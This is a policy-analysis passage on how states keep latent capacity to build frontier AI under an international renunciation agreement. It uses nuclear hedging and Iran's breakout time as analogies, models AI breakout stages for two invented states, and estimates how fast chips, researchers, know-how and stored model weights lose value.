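A state can also be latent without a strategy. Ford (2024), a former American official, argues in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* that latency is the default condition of the nuclear age, because almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a bomb if it wanted to. The point goes back to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which recognized that any country with a civil nuclear plant might seize it for weapons. Ford adds that nobody worries much about Germany's part in a uranium enrichment consortium.

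Narang's scheme has no proper place for a state that has an enrichment plant but no intent to build nuclear weapons. Technical hedging is the closest category, but Narang describes the intent behind it as "not entirely absent". An outsider who sees the plant and no acute threat to the state will probably call it a technical hedger anyway.

This sort of latency is cheap in AI. The Korean model that scored 47 points came from Motif Technologies, a company with fewer than thirty employees, $17 million in funding and 768 Nvidia chips. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for the model, including experiments, cost about $15 million at today's prices, and they rate it the best open model built outside China. The judges then eliminated Motif from the tournament. The government had thus decided to stop supporting the company behind South Korea's most impressive demonstration that summer,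 and Motif may have to move abroad to find money and chips.

One way to separate unchosen latency from hedging is to ask whether an asset would exist if the state had no interest in keeping its options open. Korean companies plan 18.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2035, and Kan and colleagues expect them to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. Most of these data centres would presumably be built anyway, though they would also let Korea expand its own AI work quickly. The rule against foreign components is harder to explain this way, because it makes the models harder to build and does little for their users. The test is imperfect, since governments also subsidize many things for votes or pride, but it helps identify spending that has no ordinary explanation.

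### Hedging with other countries' models

Some states may prefer to secure access to foreign models rather than train their own. The Emirates are the clearest example. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports agreements covering public services, energy and investment, while Gulf funds discuss joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

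Access is not hedging on Levite's definition, because it gives the state no capacity of its own to build anything. It is more like the guarantee in Narang's second question. Access reduces what a state loses by renouncing frontier AI without bringing it closer to a training run, so it should appeal to everyone in a negotiation.

The weakness is that the supplier can withdraw it. The United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models within days of their release, after officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls by 1 July without ever explaining them (Zafar 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it alarmed European and Canadian leaders, who saw that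 Washington could cut off their projects at will (Martindale 2026, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*).

Switzer points out that a state with a nuclear guarantee acts on its belief in the protector, not on the signed document. By that standard, the cut-off weakened every access agreement with an American company, including those whose terms hadn't changed.

Kan and colleagues conclude that a state can fully escape this dependence only by training its own model on its own chips. That seems too strong, because South Korea's chips will come from Nvidia, so building a model mostly moves the dependence from the model to the hardware. This still helps, because chips already in the country keep working after an embargo, while a foreign company can switch off its service overnight. A downloaded open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, is just as hard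 to take back, but it falls behind as newer models appear, and its developer may stop publishing new ones.

### Inferring intention from capability

The most serious criticism of the typology is that it can be circular. An analyst sees a reprocessing plant, concludes that the state is hedging, and then uses the hedging to explain the plant. Levite's 2019 chapter is about this error. Narang's scheme is open to the same error because three of its five indicators are technical achievements. Dizikes reports that Narang's model correctly predicts more than 85 per cent of the historical cases, but Narang also decided which strategy each state had followed, which makes the figure less impressive.

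Switzer finds another circularity in Narang's first question. Narang asks whether a state that is considering the bomb faces a threat, but hostile neighbours lead a state to consider it in the first place. Shaw objects that Narang studied only states that had explored nuclear weapons, so the findings don't cover the majority that never did. This gap matters more for AI, because an agreement would have to cover many states that have data centres but no particular plans.

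According to Narang, India was a hard hedger for a quarter of a century, held back by disagreement at home. Gaurav Kampani objects, in Thompson's summary, that Narang hasn't ruled out a shortage of materials and technical skill as the cause. South Korea's unmet target raises the same problem, and a published score makes the problem much easier to see than it is in a secret weapons programme.

Narang has a fair reply to part of this. The two questions concern threats and alliances, which an analyst can check without looking at reactors. Thompson tried to do this by replacing the technical indicators with public records of military disputes and alliances. The scheme also predicts that a state should move towards the bomb if its security guarantee weakens and back away if the guarantee recovers. These predictions can fail, so the scheme isn't wholly circular. But an analyst still has to judge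 what the state intended, and for that Levite recommends good primary documents, which usually take decades to appear.

South Korea's case shows that the prediction about guarantees is hard to test on AI. The country's access to American models became less certain in June and its ambitions had grown by October, as Narang would expect. But Ryu traced the change to Mythos, which Anthropic had previewed two months before the cut-off, and South Korea's own models were also disappointing. Any of these three factors could have led to the same budget.

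Switzer concludes that the typology is a valuable heuristic but not a testable model, and roughly the same is true for AI. The categories help in deciding what to ask a government, such as why a rule forbids foreign components or what would make it resume training. They are a poor basis for deciding how many chips it may safely keep, because a technical hedger that loses an ally or gains an enemy can become a hard hedger without buying any more chips.

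## Breakout time as a measure of latency

Nuclear specialists usually define breakout time narrowly, as Albessard did for Japan. For Iran, it is the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not the time needed to build a usable weapon. *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy* (Eisenstadt 2023) specifies that the term covers an open attempt to produce the uranium at a state's declared enrichment plants.

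Most estimates define "enough" uranium for a bomb as the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of metal at 90 per cent enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) points out that experienced nuclear powers have built warheads with less, but that a beginner would probably need at least this much because it would waste some in manufacture.

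### A one-year rule for Iran

To estimate breakout time, an analyst divides the enrichment work that remains by the rate at which the state's centrifuges can do it. Engineers measure this work in separative work units, and making 28 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 of them. Reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the total effort, because natural uranium has about 140 atoms of the unwanted isotope, uranium-238, for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium at 20 per cent has only four. A state with a large stock at that level has therefore nearly finished the work.

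In 2013 Iran was running more than 10,000 of its first-generation IR-1 centrifuges and held about 200 kilograms of uranium gas at 20 per cent, almost enough for a bomb after further enrichment. Its breakout time was two to three months. The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) between Iran, six powers and the European Union restricted Iran's centrifuges, stockpile and enrichment level. For ten years Iran could enrich with only 5,060 IR-1s. For fifteen years it could not enrich above 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas at that level.

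A rough calculation shows how these limits produced a breakout time of about twelve months. If each IR-1 does 0.9 units of work a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550. The permitted stock would save some 900 of the 5,400 units needed, which leaves about a year's work. Limiting only the centrifuges would have achieved much less, because Iran could have used its old stock of 20 per cent enriched uranium to finish in a couple of months with the same 5,060 machines.

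According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, the negotiators' realistic goal was to make breakout harder and less attractive, not impossible. They also accepted that the one-year breakout time would shrink once the limits began to expire in 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), which had seen Iran's confidential enrichment plan, expected a breakout time of four months by the agreement's thirteenth year.

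### From a year to a week

The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in steps it announced to inspectors. Eisenstadt calls this sort of gradual build-up at inspected plants "creep-out". By June 2020 Iran had over a tonne of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 per cent, and estimates of its breakout time ranged from three to six months. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021) puts the breakout time that December at three to four months.

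Iran started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, and estimates of its breakout time then fell to days. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* quotes a State Department official who in March 2022 put it at as little as one week. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week". Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants the following month and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, so nobody outside Iran can now make a reliable estimate. The IAEA believes that the stockpile, including 440.9 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to up to 60 per cent, is still in the country.

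Iran's breakout time had fallen about fiftyfold, yet American intelligence concluded in 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association had warned in 2020 that breakout time measures whether a state can build a weapon, not whether it has decided to do so, and that Iran was shortening it to win relief from sanctions.

### What the number left out

Breakout time is also a poor guide to how soon a state would have a bomb. When the JCPOA negotiations ended, American intelligence thought Iran would need a year to design and build the device, and could do that work while it enriched the uranium, which would also have taken about a year. In April 2022 a State Department official still estimated that weaponization would take about a year. On those estimates, the time to a first bomb hardly changed while breakout time fell from a year to a week. Other estimates differed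 widely. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put the time to a bomb at two years, and America's top general said "several months" in 2023 without explaining why.

Other states still had good reason to watch the uranium. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment needs large plants or leaves detectable emissions, whereas people can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. If Iran had made enough material for a bomb and hidden it, other states might have lost their last good chance to intervene, even with a year's work left on the weapon.

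Secret sites are a more damaging omission. The twelve-month figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, where inspectors would almost certainly have noticed. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* considers covert facilities more probable, so the figure gave a precise time for the less likely route. Eisenstadt lists five states, including Iran, that tried "sneak-out" at undeclared plants, and notes that all five were caught before they succeeded. That record supports strong inspections, but it doesn't make the twelve-month figure more informative.

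Iran could ship out its uranium and dismantle its centrifuges to meet the limits, but its engineers would keep what they had learned, including which designs worked. The Arms Control Association (2022) expected their experience with advanced centrifuges to have perhaps a slight effect on breakout time if both sides returned to the deal. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* was more pessimistic, saying that a one-year breakout time might soon be unattainable. State Department officials also concluded that breakout time under a restored agreement would be less than a year.

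Breakout time was still useful in negotiations, because diplomats could use it to trade centrifuges against uranium. A state with less of one could keep more of the other. Negotiators of an AI agreement would need a similar measure to decide, for example, how many chips Estmark may keep if it disbands its training team.

### The stages of an AI breakout

The slowest step towards a frontier model varies from state to state, so an estimate for AI has to cover all of them. A simple formula, offered as an illustration and not an established method, is

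*B* = max(*S*, *C*, *D*) + *E* + *T* + *R*

Here *B* is breakout time, *S* the time to assemble staff, *C* the time to obtain chips, and *D* the time to build or convert data centres. *E* is the time for experiments before the main training run, *T* the time for the run itself, and *R* the time to refine the model afterwards. A state can hire people, order chips and prepare data centres at the same time, so only the slowest of those three adds to breakout time. The remaining stages mostly follow one another, though researchers could do small experiments on rented machines during construction.

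There is little evidence about how long it takes to assemble staff. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was founded in 2023, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*, and was training models on 100,000 chips by the autumn of 2024. So a rich company recruiting in America can assemble a capable team in well under two years. A state that has to persuade its researchers to come home may take longer.

Depending on the supplier, a state might get chips within a few months or not at all. China's Huawei makes its own chips but is short of fast memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

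Construction times for data centres are much better documented. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in a directory based on satellite images and company records, dates the start of work at xAI's Memphis site to 24 April 2024 and its first 100,000 H100-equivalents to 2 September. NVIDIA (2024) says construction took 122 days and training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. That speed depended on having a disused factory to convert. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, note that 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project.

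Larger sites take longer to build, though not in proportion to their size. Work on xAI's next site began in February 2025, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site had 278,000 H100-equivalents within eight months and 1.1 million within sixteen. The American sites that Epoch followed for *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt of power. A Chinese site that uses domestic chips progressed more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's first building opened after 20 months, and the site took 34 months to reach 81,000 H100-equivalents.

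Waiting for electricity can delay a data centre longer than construction does. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the building shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, while the average wait for power is four years. xAI shortened the wait at Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines across the state border. A government could also prepare in advance by keeping empty buildings with power and cooling. It would then have done most of the slow work without owning any chips, since Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days between a finished roof and a working data centre.

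A state that already has a working data centre only needs to move out its customers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, which by then had 276,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch assumes Anthropic was using them by 1 June.

The length of the training run depends on its size and the number of chips, as with Estmark's three-day run at the agreement's limit. Epoch AI finds that developers' typical training runs have lengthened by 20 per cent a year since 2010. In a separate analysis, it argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. A long run commits a developer to its starting methods while better ones appear, so a state in a hurry would probably use more chips instead.

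The main run also needs a lot of preparation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models that come first. Berg and Ho add that tests at increasing scale take time even when a project has plenty of chips. After the run, developers train the model further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Any estimate of how long a state would need for this is largely guesswork.

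### Two worked examples

Suppose Estmark decides to break out. It has 100,000 H100-equivalents in running data centres and an intact laboratory. Velland, another invented state, has good researchers in its universities and companies but no large cluster, so it has to build one of the same size. Each wants to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the limit in Estmark's agreement.

| Stage, in months | Estmark | Velland |
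|---|---:|---:|
| Assemble staff | 0 | 6 |
| Obtain chips | 0 | 6 |
| Convert or build data centres | 1 | 16 |
| Run experiments | 2 | 2 |
| Train the model | 1 | 1 |
| Refine the model | 2 | 2 |
| **Breakout time** | **6** | **21** |

The one month for conversion is based on the Colossus 1 handover, the 16 months for building come from Berg and Ho, and the length of the run is calculated. The other figures are assumptions. Two months of experiments on the full cluster would use twice as much compute as the run, which is consistent with Denain and Wu's finding that the final run uses a minority of total compute.

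In Estmark, research takes four of the six months, split between experiments and refinement, so doubling the number of chips would cut only about two weeks from the run itself. If the laboratory had finished its experiments before the decision, breakout time would fall to four months. The ban on research into better training methods therefore matters, as does the limit on FLOP. The month for conversion may be optimistic, because Colossus 1 was a single site designed for training, whereas Estmark would have to link several data centres and take machines away from hospitals and banks.

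Construction takes up 16 months of Velland's 21-month breakout time. If Velland matched xAI's record of four months, staff and chips would become the slowest stages, and breakout would take 11 months. A four-year wait for electricity would raise breakout time to 53 months. But if a foreign company rented Velland a suitable cluster, it could skip construction, and breakout would also take 11 months. Other countries' rental rules can therefore affect Velland's breakout time more than anything it builds at home.

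Velland would also give much more warning than Estmark. Satellites could observe Velland's construction site for more than a year, whereas Estmark's data centres would look much the same from above before and after the decision.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses construction times to propose a notice period for withdrawal. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips and is starting to build a data centre. So that members can withdraw in time to stay ahead, Finke sets the period at about four months, the record construction time. But with the later stages included, an outsider with staff ready would finish in nine months on the assumptions in the table. If Estmark gave notice on the day the outsider started building, it would wait four months, work for six, and finish a month later than the outsider. A member with more chips,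 or one allowed to prepare during the notice period, could still finish first.

### No significant quantity of AI

The target of 10²⁶ FLOP is arbitrary, and changing it greatly alters the breakout time. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take Estmark nearly ten months, raising its breakout time to about 15 months even if every other stage stayed the same. Nuclear analysts have a less arbitrary target in the significant quantity of uranium, because physics largely determines how much material a bomb needs. There is no agreed amount of computing, or level of ability, that would make an AI system decisive.

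Legal thresholds for training compute don't provide a fixed endpoint for measuring breakout time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them to identify models that deserve closer examination, and advises regulators to update them and combine them with other measures. Epoch AI expects that a threshold will cover a large number of models unless it rises over time. Because of algorithmic progress, even a correct estimate of the time a state needs to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would mean something different a few years later.

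Estmark might also start from an existing model, much as Iran could have started from partly enriched uranium. Training a model to the agreement's limit would use only a tenth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so the model would give a much smaller head start than uranium enriched to 20 per cent. But if another developer published the weights of a stronger model, Estmark could download them and might skip the main run.

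The end point also depends on rivals. A first nuclear bomb is destructive however many bombs a neighbour has, but much of a model's strategic value lies in being better than other states' models. In mid-2024 the leading AI data centres had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same as Estmark. By November 2026 Epoch AI put the largest, Colossus 2, at 1,475,000. If Estmark's rivals kept building, it could complete its forbidden run in six months and still be far behind them. If everyone had stopped, the target would stay where it was, and further growth in Estmark's computing would bring the target closer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds the same in a model of a pause between two powers.

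## How fast retained talent, chips, data and know-how lose their value

Estmark's breakout time is six months on the day it signs. Over the ten years of its agreement, chips will fail, researchers will move on and files will go out of date. How much latency Estmark loses depends on whether it is measured against the level it renounced or against the best systems in the world. The first measure is how long Estmark would need to reach that level, such as a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The second is how far it has fallen behind the best systems, which keep improving if anyone is still building them.

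An asset can stay useful for reaching the renounced level while becoming less useful for keeping up with the frontier. A chip that still works in 2036 will do the same arithmetic as it did in 2026, so it will be just as useful for reaching the renounced level, but by then it may be a trivial addition to what a leading developer owns. Neighbours who think any model above the limit is dangerous should care about the renounced level, while those who mainly fear that Estmark will overtake them should care about its distance from the frontier.

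### Chips

Meta reported in 2024 that faulty chips and faulty chip memory had interrupted training of its Llama 3 model roughly 200 times during a 54-day stretch on 16,384 H100s. If every interruption had meant a dead chip, Meta would have been losing about 8 per cent of its chips a year. The true rate was probably lower, because engineers can often reset or repair a faulty chip.

Suppose Estmark loses 8 per cent of its chips a year and replaces none. After ten years it has about 43,000 of its original 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the forbidden run takes a little over two months instead of one. Breakout time rises from six months to just over seven, or to about ten if the experiments before the run slow down as much as the run itself. Ten years of losses therefore give the other parties between one and four extra months. The delay would be longer if Nvidia stopped supplying spare parts and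 software updates, as it eventually will for any old chip.

The common claim that AI chips last about four years is based on how long developers use a chip design to train frontier models, not on how quickly chips wear out. Epoch AI counted the time from each design's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it, defining a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 that developers seem to have finished with, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. For seven older designs, the median was 2.6 years. Five designs is a small sample, and the figures are slightly high because developers publish models some weeks or months after training them.

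Developers presumably dropped most of these chips because newer ones did the same work for less money. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that training on a cluster of H200s, a 2024 chip closely related to the H100, would cost about 50 per cent more than matching it on a cluster of Nvidia's next generation. A company competing on price could not easily absorb that extra cost, but a government in a hurry to build a forbidden model could, so the end of a chip's four years at the frontier is a poor guide to whether Estmark could use it for a breakout. IFP also expects those four years to shrink, because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year instead of every two or three.

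Estmark's chips lose value much faster when measured against the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's computing capacity at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Even if no chips had failed, Estmark's stock would have gone from equalling OpenAI's at the start of that period to 6 per cent of it at the end. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace a fixed stock of chips loses more than 60 per cent of its share each year, so the failure rate hardly matters.

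The electricity to run Estmark's chips costs between $75 million and $135 million a year, which its customers already pay. This estimate assumes a price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour and a power demand of 110 to 190 megawatts, based on OpenAI's power use, which works out at 1.1 to 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

### Researchers

Suppose Estmark's larger company employs 200 people who have trained a near-frontier model. If a tenth leave each year and nobody new can get the same experience, 70 remain after ten years. If a fifth leave each year, 21 remain. These rates are guesses. Even 21 people might be enough to matter, since South Korea's Motif had fewer than thirty employees.

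Emigration is a larger risk than retirement, which should be slow in such a young field. How many people leave depends on what other countries do. If American and Chinese companies are still building frontier models, they will hire Estmark's best people, and the most ambitious will probably go first. An agreement that covers all the major powers would help Estmark keep its experts, because there would be no frontier work abroad to leave for. Some would still move into finance or medicine, but they would be living in Estmark and could return to the field.

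Those who stay may get out of practice. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study, 35 subjects spent four to eight hours learning two tasks and repeated them after a break of up to 114 days. The 31 who produced usable results forgot little of the task that needed continuous control, as riding a bicycle does, and much more of the one that consisted of a sequence of steps. They forgot more when the break was longer and when they had learned more before it.

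A few hours in a laboratory are very different from years of training models, but the result suggests that Estmark's engineers would first forget procedures, such as how to restart a large run after a hardware fault. Procedures are also the easiest things to write down. The engineers would keep using most of their other skills, because the agreement lets them train models with up to 10²⁵ FLOP.

Departures probably do more damage than lack of practice. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used ambulance company records to separate the two, and found that staff turnover caused about twice as much knowledge loss as the fading of individual skills. Ambulance crews are like teams doing a training run in that they are small and work under pressure, but they record far less of their work. The obvious way for Estmark to limit its losses would be to pay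 people to stay. At half a million dollars each, 200 people would cost $100 million a year.

### What shipyards and aircraft makers forgot

Economists have studied how organizations lose know-how by looking at shipyards and aircraft factories whose output rose and fell. They usually treat experience as a stock. Each ship or aircraft built adds to the stock, some of it disappears every month, and the larger it is, the fewer hours of labour the next unit takes. If the hours per unit go up again after a slow period, economists infer that some experience was lost.

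The most famous case is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post by kingcnut that quotes César Hidalgo, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards' knowledge decayed by 15 to 25 per cent a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would have between 3 and 14 per cent of its knowledge left after a year. If AI laboratories lost knowledge as quickly, a short pause would achieve most of what disarmament is meant to achieve.

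They probably don't, because the estimate for the ships has not held up. Peter Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from records in the National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were making. A yard that switches to a more complicated ship needs more hours, which looks like forgetting in cruder data. With the better data, the rates of forgetting were much smaller and, in Thompson's words, "may well be zero". According to Hidalgo's second-hand account, Thompson's corrected rate was 3 to 6 per cent a month, which would leave roughly half to two-thirds of the knowledge after a year.

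Aircraft production offers better evidence that organizations forget. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard used Lockheed's records of the labour spent on each L-1011 TriStar, an airliner whose output fell steeply in the 1970s and later recovered. Each aircraft took more hours to build when production slowed. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 39 per cent of its experience each year, and found that experience carried over only partly to a new version of the plane.

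Strikes provide a cleaner test, because production workers stop all at once. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski examined costs for the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80, in the months around a strike. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?* reports that costs rose slightly just before and after the strike and soon returned to normal. Managers had taken the strikers' places on the production line, so the firms kept people who knew how to do the work. This suggests that an organization can temporarily lose most of its workforce and recover quickly if a core of experienced people stays. It doesn't refute Benkard, who studied a slow period that lasted years.

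None of these factories is much like an AI company. Shipyards hired thousands of inexperienced workers and lost many of them, and a welder's skill leaves no record. AI researchers work in small teams, and most of what they do ends up in code. An architecture and engineering firm is a closer comparison, and *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no loss of knowledge in seven years of one such firm's projects. The firm was still taking on work, as Estmark's companies would be with their permitted models. One firm is limited evidence, but together with Thompson's correction it makes a loss near zero plausible for a team that keeps working. Benkard's 39 per cent a year is a reasonable upper estimate for a team that has mostly stopped.

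### Could the bomb be uninvented?

Those studies measure how much more slowly a factory works after a break. A renunciation also raises the harder question of whether a skill can disappear altogether. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that it can, in a qualified sense. If a generation of weapon designers retired without training successors, anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of it.

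Their argument rests on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. People acquire it by doing the work, usually beside someone who already knows how.

The history of the atomic bomb shows how large a part tacit know-how can play. The first plan for Los Alamos, the laboratory where the United States designed its bomb, was for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. The physicists thought the rest would be easy once they had the fissile material. Less than three years later, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, and most of their hardest problems had been practical, such as casting explosives without bubbles.

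The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years to copy the same bomb, with help from more than twenty people who had been at Los Alamos. Pakistan reportedly had a proven Chinese design and still spent several years on the implosion system. American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer with the right physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s there were only about fifty good designers. One had tried to write a classified textbook of everything a designer knows, but gave up.

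This evidence is weaker than it appears. The Soviet and British programmes also had to produce plutonium, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. Every well-documented programme outside the United States seems to have succeeded with its first test, which is hard to explain if the skill is so difficult to recreate. The American designers were resisting a nuclear test ban at the time, so they had a motive to stress how much depended on their judgement. They had also worked on highly refined warheads, while a simple bomb leaves more room for error. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

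The history supports the claim that a state which has lost its experienced people needs years to regain what it could once do in months, but "uninvented" overstates the loss. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons programme, alongside the loss of its materials and institutions. This seems better than treating the erosion as a substitute for those other losses.

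Training a frontier model also takes tacit knowledge. Engineers have to judge which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale, and whether to stop a run that starts behaving oddly or wait for it to recover. But they can learn this faster than a bomb designer could. Nuclear tests were rare and expensive and destroyed most of the instruments near them, while an AI engineer can train a small model in an afternoon and inspect every number inside it. Software can also be copied exactly, whereas one of the sources MacKenzie quotes says that the documents for a nuclear weapon were never exact enough to ensure that a factory could make the same thing twice.

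xAI's quick start points the same way. But the company could hire from a large community of people who were already training such models, and this is where the comparison with Estmark becomes less reassuring for anyone hoping to restart. Ten years into a worldwide renunciation, the community would have shrunk everywhere. A state starting again then might be closer to Britain in 1947 than to xAI in 2023.

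### Data and weights

Files don't wear out if someone copies them to new drives now and then. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive that costs a few hundred dollars. Guarding it costs more, and security was one reason for Anthropic's recent training delay.

Old data are nearly as good as new for reaching the renounced level. Text that was good enough to train a frontier model in 2026 would still be good enough to train the same model in 2036, although the model would lack information about the ten years between. Rivals that kept building would have gathered newer text, harder exercises and records of people working with AI systems, so Estmark's data would fall behind theirs.

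If the frontier keeps moving, weights lose their value faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that lag persists, in about half a year anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best secret one. Estmark's best model was already a few months behind at signing, so its lead over open-weight models might last only a few months more. The model wouldn't become less capable, though, and if all the major developers stopped, including those that publish their weights, it could stay valuable for the whole ten years.

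### A stored model as retained know-how

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on people holding tacit knowledge, but trained models complicate this. Anyone can store and copy a model's weights like a document, but no one can read them as instructions, so they are not explicit knowledge by MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition. Until recently this made little difference, because models could not do the work of the people who built them. By 2026 they write code and carry out research tasks, so a file could preserve some of what Estmark's engineers know after they leave.

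The most important know-how probably comes from a model combined with the Estmark company's own archive of code, run logs and messages in which engineers argued about what had gone wrong. Any capable open-weight model has learned a good deal about training models from published papers and code, and Velland can download one as easily as Estmark can, but Velland lacks the archive. A new team would once have needed months to make sense of such an archive. A model could read it in a day or so and answer questions about it, and the answers might be better if the company had trained the model on the archive beforehand.

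MacKenzie considered an earlier version of this idea, using the term "black boxes" for machines that do work that once took human skill. By the 1990s a state could buy computers as fast as the ones American weapon designers used in the early 1970s, and some of the programs to run on them. Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, a press for shaping explosives, high-speed cameras and relevant software, and had plenty of trained scientists, but when it lost the Gulf War in 1991 it had still not solved all the problems of designing a weapon or producing the material for one. Its people needed time to learn how to use what they had bought.

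Unlike a furnace, a model can help staff learn. It can explain the archive, suggest an experiment, write the code for it and interpret the result. But it can only draw on what somebody recorded. If the engineers settled important questions in conversation, the archive will contain their decisions but not their reasons. Inexperienced staff would also have trouble telling good advice from bad, and a mistake in a month-long run would waste much of the month. They could reduce that risk by practising on small models first.

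Suppose Estmark's whole team has left by the tenth year, but its chips still work. If it needs six months to assemble a new team, as Velland does, its breakout time rises from six months to 11. If a stored model and the archive halve the time needed for staff, breakout takes eight months. The model and archive could therefore remove much of the delay that the other parties had expected from the team's departure, in this case three months out of five. The halving is an assumption, and a new team might also be slower at the experiments.

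A stored model is probably Estmark's most durable asset for reaching the level of capability it renounced. It costs almost nothing to keep, can be copied to several places, and isn't lost when staff resign. Training a successor with it also requires chips, so the durable asset is the model and chips together. The model has no such advantage for catching up with a moving frontier, because it becomes outdated as quickly as any other set of weights. No one has yet tried to restart a frontier programme from a stored model after the team had gone, so the claim rests on what models can do in laboratories that still have many experts.

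The table gives rough rates for Estmark. The figures for the growth in computing and the lag of open-weight models come from Epoch AI. The other rates and all the costs are estimates, and several are little better than guesses.

| Asset | Yearly loss against the renounced level | Loss against a moving frontier | Confidence | Yearly upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Up to 8%, if nobody replaces them | About 60% of their share of computing capacity each year | Medium | $75–135 million in electricity; customers pay most of it |
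| Experienced researchers | 10–20% | Higher, because rivals hire them | Low | About $100 million in salaries for 200 people |
| The team's shared know-how | Near zero with regular permitted training; up to 40% without it | Much of it within a few years | Low | The cost of permitted training runs |
| Training data | Near zero | Gradual, over several years | Low | Storage, probably under $1 million |
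| Weights | Zero, if someone keeps copies | Free models catch up in 6–7 months, judging by cyber skills | High for the renounced level, medium for the frontier | A few hundred dollars for drives, and far more for security |
| Know-how in a stored model and archive | Near zero for whatever people recorded | Same as weights | Low | Same as weights, plus chips to run the model |

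## How the falling cost of a fixed capability weakens a renunciation

Estmark's chips, staff and know-how lose value over the ten years of its agreement, but the capability it renounced also becomes easier to reach. At signing, the forbidden model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If researchers anywhere find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, and the method gets out, Estmark gains latency because it is much closer to that model, even if it hasn't hired anyone or bought a chip.

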